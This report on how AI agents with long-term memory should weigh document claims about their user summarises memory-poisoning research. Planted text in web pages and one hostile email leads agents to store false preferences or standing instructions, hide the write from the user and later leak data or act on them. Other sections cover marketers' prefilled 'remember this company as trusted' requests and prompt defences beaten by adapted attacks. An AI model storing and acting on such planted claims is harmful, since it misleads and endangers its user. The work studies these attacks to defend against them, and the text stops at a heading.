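# When an AI agent should believe what documents say about its own user

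## What does it mean for an AI agent to believe something about its user?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans, reasons and uses tools to carry out real tasks. That is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy summarises it. An agent may read its user's email, compare flights, fill in forms or pay bills. The person it acts for is its principal, who here is always the user.

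On its own, a language model works from its context window, the text it can process at one time, and keeps nothing after the session ends. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls the context window short-term memory. Long-term memory is a store outside the model that lasts from session to session. It can hold facts about a user and the user's preferences, goals, constraints, relationships and past experiences, according to the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

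Ordinary consumer products now have such memories. ChatGPT has had one since April 2024. At first it wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also gone through past chats and written up whatever looks useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes this method and its 2026 successor. Claude's memory is a list of short files that the user can read, edit and delete. The same files serve the chat assistant and Cowork, an agent that users can give whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

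### Writing, retrieving and using a memory

Suppose a user called Mara tells her agent that she lives in Oslo. For the remark to be useful to her later, the agent has to store a note of it (the memory write), retrieve the note in a later session, and then use it, for instance by looking for a plumber in Oslo without asking where she is.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put these steps into two short formulas. Call the memory M, and let the user's input U consist of a request q and any document d that comes with it. A writing mechanism W picks out what to keep:

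M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session the user sends a new input U′. A retrieval mechanism R selects notes from the enlarged memory, often those closest in meaning to the request, and the model G produces its response y from the request and the notes together:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The document d appears in the first formula (inside U) but not the second. By the time the agent acts, it has only what was kept of the document in the note. If the note omits where the claim came from, the model cannot recover the source.

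The formulas simplify by treating writing to memory as only adding notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) points out that a well-designed memory also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. A new note can therefore replace an old one.

Dash and colleagues distinguish four triggers for writing to memory: an explicit command to remember something, a standing policy in the agent's own instructions ("save what is relevant"), the compression of a long session into a summary, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure. Users rarely give the explicit command. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found that only 4% came from a request to remember or forget. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) audited the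 chats of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that the system had made over 95% of the entries unprompted. Both teams searched for trigger words such as "remember", so they would have missed requests in unusual wording, but hardly enough of them to change the result. Since the system mostly decides what enters memory, any standard for what to write has to be built into the system, because the user is usually not there to apply one.

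### Belief without a theory of mind

In this report, an agent *believes* a claim about its user when it has stored the claim and its later behaviour relies on it. If the agent never retrieves a note, the note has no effect on its behaviour, so the agent doesn't believe it. If the agent retrieves a note but checks it with Mara before acting, it doesn't believe the note yet.

This notion of belief is deliberately thin, and the argument doesn't require the agent to have an inner life. Philosophers commonly take belief to be a mental state, an attitude towards the truth of some proposition, but they disagree about what having one involves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes *representational* accounts, which are based on an internal representation of the proposition, from *dispositional* accounts, which are based on behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that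 a wide range of these accounts would grant beliefs to language agents, though it allows that psychofunctionalism, which defines belief through an empirical theory of human cognition, might not. Because it is controversial whether AI systems have minds, David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that one can speak of their "models" and "probabilities", which are more neutral terms. This report keeps the word "belief" because the literatures on testimony and on belief revision both use it.

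*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that the beliefs one might ascribe to a language model are unstable, because a change of context easily alters them and models readily take the description of a situation as a cue to play a role. This makes it hard to know what a model believes "in itself", but it is less of a problem for memory. A stored note stays the same from one session to the next, and one can read, date and delete it. The model may still rely on the note more firmly for some requests than for others, so belief in the working sense comes in degrees, but there is a definite text to ask about. Du compares memory to what control theorists call a belief state, a summary of past observations that stands in for a world the agent cannot observe directly. Mara's agent cannot see where she lives, so it uses the note instead.

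### Facts, preferences and standing instructions

A user claim is any statement about the user, and it makes a difference what sort of statement it is.

A *fact* about Mara, such as her address, is true or false regardless of what anyone writes about it. A *preference* guides choices made on her behalf. In an example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a marketing page gets an assistant to store that the user prefers a certain brand of drinks, which then biases its later shopping advice. A *standing instruction* tells the agent what to do whenever some condition comes up. Their example is a note that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular outside address. An agent that believes the note will send files to a stranger.

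*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions, ranking stored claims by how much of the agent's conduct each one affects: description, attribute, preference, rule, permission. An attribute, the paper's word for a fact about someone, affects only answers about that person. A preference guides choices, a rule applies whenever its condition is met, and a permission changes what the agent is allowed to do. Permissions are also unusual because they take effect only when someone entitled to give them does so. If Mara never gave a permission, there is none, however many documents mention it, because a document can at best be evidence that she gave it.

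The ranking measures how much of an agent's behavior a belief constrains, not how much harm the belief could cause if it were wrong. A wrong entry about a drug allergy constrains little of what an agent does, but it could still hurt Mara more than a wrongly paid bill.

The user has told her agent that she lives in Oslo, and the agent has stored this. Later, while doing other work, the agent reads documents that contain three more claims about her.

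| Claim | Kind | What the agent does if it believes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mara is allergic to penicillin | Fact | Enters the allergy on medical forms and rules out penicillin |
| B. Mara has moved to Lisbon | Fact, in conflict with the stored "Oslo" | Searches, books and ships as if she lived in Lisbon |
| C. Mara wants one supplier's invoices paid without being asked | Standing instruction (on Li and colleagues' scale, a permission) | Pays the invoices |

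Claim A appears in both a doctor's letter and a web page unrelated to Mara's medical care. Mara has said nothing about any of the three claims, and each might be true.

### "Mara is p" and "the document says Mara is p"

An agent that reads the doctor's letter could note either "Mara is allergic to penicillin" or "A letter from a doctor says that Mara is allergic to penicillin". The second note is true as long as the letter contains that statement, even if the doctor mixed up two patients. Li and colleagues make the same point about a web page which states that a product has been approved. A note of that statement is accurate as a report of the page, and the mistake is to turn it into the principal's own policy.

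For claim B the difference decides whether there is a contradiction at all. "Mara lives in Oslo" and "Mara lives in Lisbon" cannot both be right, if she has one home. "Mara lives in Oslo" and "A document says that Mara has moved to Lisbon" can stand side by side indefinitely. For claim A, the attributed form leaves the agent able to see later that it has two sources, and which two. (Logicians have exact ways of writing all this down; the plain version will do for now.)

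Memory systems often lose track of who made a claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two histories that can produce the same note, "The user lives in Seattle". In one, the user says where she lives, and in the other, a third party reports it and she never confirms it. Only the first would justify changing her profile, but the note no longer shows which one it came from. Even if the third party was right, the note now seems to justify actions that an unconfirmed report could not.

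Sometimes the instructions themselves cause the loss. An extraction prompt printed in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) instructs the model to use speaker names and timestamps when the input has them. When it doesn't, as with raw document text, the model is to "treat the input as a factual source" and extract the propositions. The prompt also requires every fact to stand alone, without its context. The resulting notes are tidy and easy to search, but a model following this prompt would record any page's claims about Mara as facts.

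An agent that stored only the attributed form would avoid this, but it would still eventually have to decide whether to believe the claim. When Mara asks it to book her a flight home, it has to pick a city or ask her. Attribution delays the decision until then, which is often worth doing because more evidence may have come in.

### Storing a falsehood, losing a truth

An agent can store a false claim about its user or fail to keep a true one. Nguyen and colleagues describe both errors as problems of admission. A memory that admits too much turns passing remarks into lasting features of the user, and one that admits too little discards what a later request will need. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. By default, Anthropic's product stores nothing about health, so claim A would stay out of Claude's memory whether it was true or false. Users who want the agent to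 remember a gluten allergy can switch the category on.

Both errors can occur without an attacker. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing memory systems make mistakes when extracting and updating notes from ordinary conversations, and that these mistakes carry over into answers. In one of its illustrations, a user says her new fascination with parrots has made her rethink her old dislike of them, and the system records that she dislikes parrots. Zaman and Hoque saw ChatGPT's memory record passing symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. An attacker can make things much worse. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, planted claims entered memory in fewer than a tenth of attempts on one model's hardest set and in nearly all attempts on another.

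Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared the two errors directly in *MemDoctor*. They took questions that an agent running on a mid-sized open model could answer from its memory, then altered the records that held the answers. They removed the needed fact in 130 cases and replaced it with a plausible wrong value in 133. The agent then worked through the rest of the dialogue, merging and rewriting its notes as usual, and answered the question again. As a control, they reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any facts.

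Wrong values did more damage than omissions. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory, compared with 65% of the omissions. Wrong values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points over the control, while omissions raised it by 25. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a wrong value, the agent quoted the corrupted record as its evidence. When asked to check its work without being told that the answer was wrong, the model found no fault in two thirds of these cases. Failures rose by 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer, and by 68 points when none did.

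So a falsehood is harder to get rid of than a gap, at least in this setting. The experiment planted one error at a time in one model's memory and counted every wrong answer as equally bad, so its results don't show which error would do more harm in a given case. A gap may be worse in Du's example of an agent that does medical triage, where a missed allergy record could be life-threatening. If the agent believes claim A and it is false, Mara may go without a drug she could have taken, but if claim A is true and the agent has lost it, she may be given a drug she should not take.

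Both errors outlast the conversation in which they arise. When a chatbot misreads a document and says something wrong about Mara without storing it, she can correct it on the spot, and if she doesn't, the mistake ends with the session. A stored mistake comes back in later sessions, when the document is no longer in view. Dash, Ge and colleagues contrast this with prompt injection, which hides commands in text that a model will read. Prompt injection requires the hostile text to be present every time, while poisoning a memory takes one successful write. The agent's later actions also shape what it writes next, so one bad note can spoil others. Anthropic tells users that if they correct a company's old name in one memory file, every later conversation will get it right. A wrong name written to that file would also carry over to every later conversation.

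A note that was true when written can become false if nobody updates it. OpenAI describes a user who mentions being in Singapore and wanting dinner, flies home, and later asks what is still open for takeaway. The assistant, relying on its old note, recommends all-night places in Singapore. Mara's "Oslo" note could also become outdated, so her agent cannot ignore every document that disagrees with it.

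Two questions remain. The first is what entitles the agent to believe a claim about Mara from a source such as a doctor's letter or a web page. Philosophers have long asked this about people, under the heading of testimony. The second is how a new claim, if it is at least somewhat credible, should change what the agent already believes, which is the subject of the formal theory of belief revision. Claim B raises both questions, because the agent has to decide whether to trust the document and, if it does, what to do with its existing belief about Oslo.

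## What do current agents do with claims about their users?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, including how they should handle text they read while working for someone. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build products on Claude, and from users. Shared documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. If Mara shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them and act on the guidance Mara has given, rather than simply carry them out.

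OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, the developer's messages, the user's messages and weak defaults. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer gives a shop's assistant a quoted note of a customer's preferences and asks it to follow the note on style only. The note includes requests for a thank-you at the end of every reply and for whatever shipping discount the customer asks for. In the correct reply, the assistant includes the thank-you and refuses the discount.

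Users can also give documents authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's own instruction files. OpenAI leaves such cases to the model's judgement, with some guidance. It advises that an instruction file in the working folder probably deserves more trust than a stray text file among the downloads, and that a random web page deserves none. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates to the Model Spec. The August 2026 update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, but neither entry mentions a change to the rule on untrusted data.

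These rules mostly cover whose instructions a model should follow, not which claims it should believe. A model that reads "Mara has moved to Lisbon" can treat the sentence as information rather than an instruction, as both companies ask, and still have to decide whether it is true. Anthropic comes closest to a rule on this when it suggests that Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. That is sensible, but it gives little help in deciding whether to believe a doctor's letter.

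Claim C, that Mara wants one supplier's invoices paid without checking with her first, is even more awkward. It is phrased as a statement about her wishes, so it contains no instruction for the agent to refuse. But if the agent believes it, the agent will pay the invoices. A model that refuses to obey documents but believes what they say about its user's wishes will therefore still end up obeying them.

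### What memory may hold

The published limits on memory are mostly about which subjects agents remember. ChatGPT's training discourages it from remembering sensitive details such as health unless the user asks, according to OpenAI. Claude's memory excludes government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, according to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* reports that Claude also leaves out race, ethnicity, gender identity, religion and political beliefs unless the user changes a setting. These are privacy filters, so they don't keep false claims on other subjects out of memory, such as the move to Lisbon or the supplier's invoices.

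Memory can now draw on a wider range of material. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. Google lets Gemini personalise answers using a user's photos and "insights derived from these", saved data in Search, Maps and Shopping, and YouTube history. An insight derived from a photo is an inference about the user that may not have been stated anywhere.

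ChatGPT can show the sources behind a personalised answer, and the user can open a listed file or email and correct a saved memory. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, and its page describes no step at which the system checks whether a file or email is right about the user. The user has to notice and correct any error afterwards. Google warns of inaccurate responses and "over-personalization" in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*.

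### From a false claim in a document to an action

In May 2026 Pulipaka and colleagues published a detailed test of memory poisoning, which means getting an agent to store false or harmful content by placing it in material the agent will read. They built 700 pairs of a document and a fabricated claim about the user. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings, code, patents and financial transcripts. In 500 pairs (the "behaviour" set), the claim was about how the assistant should talk to the user or what the user likes and believes. In the other 200 (the "action" set), it was about what the agent should do with its tools.

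The researchers added text to each document to try to get the model to store the claim, and all of this text followed one reusable pattern. The simulated attacker could not see the model's instructions or memory and took no part in later conversations. A write counted as a success only if another language model judged that the stored note kept the meaning the attacker wanted.

They tested six models in two arrangements. In one, the model writes its own memory by calling a tool. In the other, the model only replies to the user, and a separate program, the memory manager, reads the exchange and selects what to store. The table gives the percentage of fabricated claims that entered memory.

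| Model | Behaviour set, model writes | Behaviour set, manager writes | Action set, model writes | Action set, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

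On the behaviour set, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the claims when it wrote its own memory, and Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. With a manager, GPT-5.5 stored 75.0% and Sonnet 4.6 stored 13.6%. Every model stored fewer false claims with the manager, though the difference was small for DeepSeek.

The researchers also tried a simpler attack from earlier work. It got behaviour claims past GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet less than 5% of the time, but succeeded in 62% to 79% of cases when Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek wrote their own memories. With a manager, its success rate against those three models was about 5% at most.

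Commercial claims (such as a liking for some brand) and claims meant to sabotage the user's work were among the easiest to plant, while invented personal attributes were among the harder ones. This is only mildly reassuring about invented allergies and addresses, because the overall rates are so high.

The surrounding software also made a large difference. Pulipaka and colleagues ran models inside imitations of one another's products, varying how a document appears to the model, how the memory tool works, and how the software separates trusted from untrusted text. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a ChatGPT-style setup and less in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. Sonnet stayed fairly resistant to action claims even in the more permissive setups, which the researchers think may come from its safety training. Any figure for GPT-5.5 therefore applies to the model in a particular product,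 and the imitation of that product may be inexact because some of the test prompts came from leaks or guesswork.

### Retrieving and using the note

To see what happens to a false note once it is stored, the researchers placed 400 of the fabricated claims among harmless memories, removed the original documents and began new sessions. Half the new requests were on a topic related to the claim and half were not.

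When a request was related to the false note, the memory system retrieved the note at least 90% of the time for every model. When the request was unrelated, the rate was 3% to 8% for behaviour claims and 13% to 18% for action claims. Models varied more in how often they relied on a retrieved note. On related requests, false behaviour claims affected GPT-5.4's responses in 42% of sessions and DeepSeek's in 85%. For false action claims, the rate ranged from 60% for Sonnet to 89% for Gemini.

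The models may have used these notes because the notes looked like ordinary helpful context. According to the researchers, a poisoned note works best when it resembles a preference, a constraint or a step in the user's usual workflow, since the model can then act on it while appearing to do just what the user asked. Good memory notes also fit this description, so a note's relevance gives the model no obvious reason to reject it.

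Multiplying the three rates gives a rough idea of the whole chain. For related requests in the behaviour set, with the model writing its own memory:

GPT-5.5: 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69 ≈ 0.40

Sonnet was much more careful about what it stored, but it relied on stored behaviour claims more readily than GPT-5.5 did, so it lost most of its lead by the end. In the paper's end-to-end figures for related requests, false behaviour claims took effect in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model, and false action claims in 3.0% to 66.0%.

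The researchers also repeated some successful laboratory attacks by hand on live websites. ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 and Claude running Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false claim in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These numbers aren't success rates for attacks in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked. Otherwise, Sonnet's result would be very hard to reconcile with the table. The results do show that attacks that succeed in the laboratory can also work on live websites.

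Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the percentages describe the models of early 2026. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra in October. The ways of failing probably carry over better than the numbers because they arise from how memory works. The model that writes a memory note cannot reliably tell the user's words from a document's, and the model that later reads the note sees only the note.

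### Warnings in the prompt

The cheapest defence is to tell the model to be careful. Pulipaka and colleagues tried four versions, all of which work through the text given to the model:

- a plain warning not to form memories from content planted in outside material;
- a refined warning, which an automatic method rewrote repeatedly to make it harder to evade;
- marking, which encloses outside content in labels that call it untrusted and adds a strict reminder not to form memories from it;
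- the plain warning combined with marking.

They then adapted the attack by optimising it again with the defence in place. This table gives the percentage of behaviour claims the models stored when they wrote their own memories. The first column of figures is for the original attack without a defence, and the others are for the adapted attack.

| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Refined warning | Marking | Warning and marking |
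|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 93.2 | 2.6 | 84.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 90.4 | 15.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 98.8 | 64.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 96.6 | 25.2 | 67.4 | 56.4 |

No defence is best for every model. The refined warning almost fully protected GPT-5.4 and did badly on Kimi, while marking did the reverse. A plain warning took Gemini from 88.6% to zero and was useless on Kimi. A developer who switches models would have to test the defence again.

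Adapting the attack made the most difference against the refined warning, raising the rate from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi and from 0.4% to 25.2% for DeepSeek (the paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek). In other cells of the table, the adapted attack did worse than the original, so it was not always the strongest attack available. A zero in the table means only that these particular attacks failed.

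The researchers checked whether the two warnings used as defences also made memory less useful, and found that models still saved what users directly asked them to save. But users rarely make such requests, so this covers a small part of what memory does. The check doesn't show whether models still saved useful information without being asked.

The team also used a separate model to scan documents for planted text, which it located with a score above 0.96. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity distinguished attacked documents from clean ones with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Defences that set a channel's trust level in advance, regardless of its content, are part of the question of which beliefs should be hardest to overturn.

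### Email, agents with tools, and advertising

An agent that reads Mara's inbox will read messages from anyone who has her address. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested what a single hostile email can do. Their benchmark has 108 cases, which cover false facts and false preferences. It runs on a real mail server, and the attacker's message arrives among harmless ones. The attacker gets one attempt and no feedback.

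They also set a stricter standard for success. The agent had to store the false memory, its reply had to give the user no sign of this, and the memory had to affect a later session. In 56 held-out test cases, the attack met all three conditions 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw is a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files. The attack also worked on other agents and a different kind of memory store, and it remained effective against several kinds of defence.

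It is hard to see Sonnet as the safe model when 71.4% of the attacks here worked all the way through. In the earlier tests, it had stored 64.2% of false behaviour claims but only 6.5% of false action claims. The numbers can't be compared directly because the cases, the software and the attack were all different, but they suggest that Sonnet's resistance depended a good deal on the attack and the setup.

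Silence is required because a user who sees that her agent has saved something odd can delete it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT tells users when it saves a memory, which gives some protection if the user sees the notice and has a reason to doubt the memory. Personal agents weaken this protection because they also work in the background. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that check an inbox on a schedule and contact the user only if something meets a condition she has set. If the agent writes to memory during such a check, there may be no conversation in which she could object.

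*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, September 2026) examines the harness, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and permissions. It tests two harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the Claude Code results are not results for Claude. A user asked the agent to answer a question from a text, PDF or image that also contained a hidden rule. The rule would make the agent leak private information during a later task, for example by adding a stranger to a calendar event. This is a false standing instruction, the same kind of claim as in the example of Mara's invoices.

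On average, the rule entered memory in 73.7% of attempts on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. In later sessions, the stored rule caused a leak 55.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. The agents still answered the users' original questions correctly in over 80% of cases, so the users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

A developer who tests an agent only in the session where it reads the document can wrongly judge it to be fairly safe. With Qwen3-Max in Claude Code, the hidden rule caused a leak in that session only 6.4% of the time, but in later sessions 70.0% of the time. The pattern isn't universal, since the same model in OpenClaw leaked somewhat more often in the first session than in later ones.

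The document's format also affected how often agents stored the rule. On Claude Code, they stored it from 91.4% of plain texts, 61.9% of PDFs and 47.5% of images, and the order was the same on OpenClaw. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the agent's task, while a PDF or an image passes through an extra tool, which makes the agent more likely to treat the content as untrusted. If that is right, part of the agents' caution came from how the files were handled rather than from any difference in the content's credibility. A warning in the prompt made agents less likely to store the rule in many settings, but it gave limited protection once the rule was in memory.

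Ordinary marketers are among those doing this outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to plant promotional memories, from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Typically, a button offered to summarise a page, and clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request that also asked it to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools for adding such buttons are easy to find.

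Microsoft counted attempted writes, whether or not they succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft also gives no denominator, so we can't tell from the count how common the practice is.

The method gets around the companies' rules by putting the request in the box where the user types, as if she had written it, rather than in a document. Under OpenAI's ranking, a user's message has authority that a web page lacks. The user clicked the button, but she asked for a summary, not for a lasting change in whom her assistant trusts.

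The content of the note is also unusual, because "This company is a trusted source" affects how the agent will treat everything the company later publishes. Microsoft points out that some of these sites also carry comments and forums, so an assistant that trusts the site may also trust whatever strangers post there. If Mara's agent stores such a note about a site, it will be more likely to believe a later page there reporting her move to Lisbon, even though nothing about the page justifies the extra trust.

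### Plain statements and lost truths

The rates in these studies are for text that someone wrote in order to get it stored. They don't show how often an agent would store a plain false sentence, such as "Mara has moved to Lisbon", with no request to remember it. That rate might be lower, since nothing prompts the agent to save the sentence. In some systems it might be higher, because a warning against planted instructions doesn't cover a sentence that contains none.

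Pulipaka and colleagues offer some evidence that obeying planted text and believing it are different failures. They examined the internals of open models and found that successful attacks drew more of the model's attention than failed ones. In a small test, however, one model attended to the planted text but stored nothing. They conclude that, for an attack to succeed, the model must also mistake the text for an instruction it should act on. Their experiments therefore mostly measure whether models obey instructions they shouldn't. An agent could believe a false sentence about Lisbon without making that mistake, simply by trusting what documents say.

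There is some evidence on honest errors, but most of it comes from conversations. The mistakes in HaluMem and in the audit of ChatGPT memories, described earlier, arose from what users themselves had said. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for the factual recall of ChatGPT's memory, which were 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Even without an attacker or a special defence, the 2026 system missed about one fact in six on OpenAI's test. The scores don't measure how many facts the system took from files, or how many of those were wrong.

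A little arithmetic shows why both kinds of measurement matter. Let p be the share of false claims among all the claims about Mara in the documents her agent reads, let f be the rate at which the agent stores the false ones, and let t be the rate at which it stores the true ones. The share of falsehoods among the claims it stores is then

pf / (pf + (1 − p)t)

The attack studies estimate f for one especially hostile kind of claim, but they don't estimate p. An f of 99.8% is compatible with an almost entirely accurate memory if attacks are rare and the agent also stores most true claims. For example, if one claim in a hundred is false and the agent stores every claim it reads, 1% of its notes are false. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the false notes are about, which could be a brand of drinks or paying invoices.

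An agent can have a low attack rate because it stores nothing from documents, in which case both f and t in the formula are zero. The reminder used in marking forbids forming memories from any outside content, true or false. If Mara gives her agent the doctor's letter and the agent follows the reminder perfectly, it will forget her penicillin allergy when the session ends, and the test will count this as a success.

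An experiment could measure both rates by planting true and false claims about the user in the same kinds of document, some with a request to remember and some without, and reporting the share of each that the agent keeps under each defence. It could also count separately the notes that record a claim together with its source. A note such as "A letter from a doctor says that Mara is allergic to penicillin" would be useful for her agent to keep, even if the agent did not yet believe the claim. Pulipaka and colleagues list user review, correction and editing based on provenance (the record of where a stored claim came from) among the defences they did not systematically evaluate.

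## May an agent believe a document by default?

In philosophy, testimony covers any case in which one party can believe something on another's word, from sworn evidence in court to a passer-by's remark that the corner shop is shut. Default trust (called non-reductionism in the literature) is the view that one may believe what one is told unless there is a reason not to. The opposing positive-reasons view is that one first needs independent grounds for thinking the source reliable.

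Both views are hard to apply to an agent that reads Mara's files, because hardly anyone who wrote them was addressing the agent. A document may not *tell* the agent anything in the sense that matters to these philosophers.

### Being told and overhearing

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, imagines a man who plainly needs to know the time. A woman tells him it is noon, and he doesn't treat this as any reason to believe it. He has no particular grounds for doubt, such as having noticed that her watch runs fast. Hinchman thinks she may fairly feel slighted, but that she would have no such complaint if he had merely overheard her say it to somebody else and ignored it.

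Hinchman's explanation is that telling someone something invites them to trust you. A speaker tells a hearer that p when she asserts p, intends his recognition of her aim to give him access to an entitlement to believe p, and he does recognise that aim. The entitlement is prima facie, meaning it holds unless something defeats it. If he accepts the invitation, he may believe her without weighing evidence of her reliability. An overhearer has not been invited to trust her, but he can still use her remark as evidence if he reasons that she is trustworthy on the question, that she evidently believes p, and that p is therefore probably true.

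Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker takes responsibility for the truth of her statement, and that this gives the hearer a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Accounts like this are called the assurance view. On the evidential view, a statement is evidence like any other, and anyone who comes across it may use it.

Moran and Hinchman disagree about overhearers. Peter Graham explains why in his review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Only the police can enforce a speed limit, but their enforcement gives every driver a reason to expect that others will mostly keep to it. Likewise, only the person addressed can hold a speaker to account, but anyone who knows this has a reason to think that the speaker can back up her statement. McMyler is closer to Hinchman. In *The epistemic significance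 of address* (2013), he argues that the people a speaker addresses may refer challenges to their belief back to her, while anyone else must answer for the belief themselves.

Suppose the letter about Mara's allergy went from a hospital doctor to her family doctor, and she keeps a copy in her files. Her agent is an overhearer. On Hinchman's view, the agent has only evidence, and it needs grounds for thinking the hospital doctor is reliable about allergies. On Moran's view, it has the same reason to believe the letter as the family doctor does, because the hospital doctor knew that a colleague would rely on the letter and could complain if it was wrong. Moran's account seems closer to the truth about this letter, since being written for a colleague rather than for software hardly makes it a worse guide to Mara's allergies.

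If nobody can identify the author of a web page, nobody can hold the author to account for what it says. But some texts that have no author in the relevant sense are still very reliable. Suppose an airline's computer sends Mara a confirmation of her flight. Moran holds, in a passage that Lawlor quotes, that being told something has its special value "only as a free declaration", and the computer declares nothing freely. The confirmation is still excellent evidence of where Mara will be on Friday, since the airline's system normally sends one only when there is a booking. The assurance view offers little help with such texts. The evidential view is more useful here because it leads us to ask how such a text comes to exist.

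Mara also gives her agent some texts herself. In one of Hinchman's examples, someone corrects a friend about the history of a paradox, then tells the friend not to take his word for it but to look it up in a certain book. He still asserts the point, but he no longer invites his friend to trust him on it. When Mara uploads a report and asks for a summary, she doesn't even assert what the report says, so her agent has her word only that she wants a summary. But if she writes "this is my allergy letter, please keep it in mind", she vouches for the letter, and the agent can rely on her word as well as the doctor's.

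Applied mechanically, the assurance view has the awkward result that only an attacker who poisons a document invites the agent's trust. The attacker wants the agent to read and believe the document, while the hospital doctor didn't address the agent, the airline's computer can't give its word, and Mara didn't vouch for anything in the report. On Hinchman's account, trust gives no entitlement to believe if the speaker is in fact untrustworthy, or if there is evidence of this that the hearer ought to have. The attacker's invitation therefore gives the agent no entitlement, but the agent can't tell from an invitation whether an attacker made it.

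It is more helpful to ask who was supposed to learn something from a sentence. Jonathan Adler, in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, notes that we presume a speaker means to inform the hearer, partly because the speaker is in a better position to know. That fits a doctor who writes to Mara about her test results, but not an email telling Mara that she has moved to Lisbon, or that she wants a supplier's invoices paid without anyone asking her first, because nobody knows either better than Mara. The sender may be repeating her own words back to her, as a removal company does when it confirms a job, or may have meant the email for her agent. A public web page that makes a claim about "the user" is more suspicious still, because its author doesn't know who will read it and would be making the same claim about every reader.

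An argument Moran makes against the evidential view bears on planted text. A detective will trust a footprint less if he learns that someone left it on purpose to lead him to a certain belief. Speakers always make their statements on purpose, so if statements were merely evidence, they would all be suspect. Graham replies in his review that this depends on the purpose, because people can also leave evidence for the finder's benefit. That seems right for agents too, since the doctor and the attacker both wrote to be believed but had different purposes.

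### Reid, Coady and Burge

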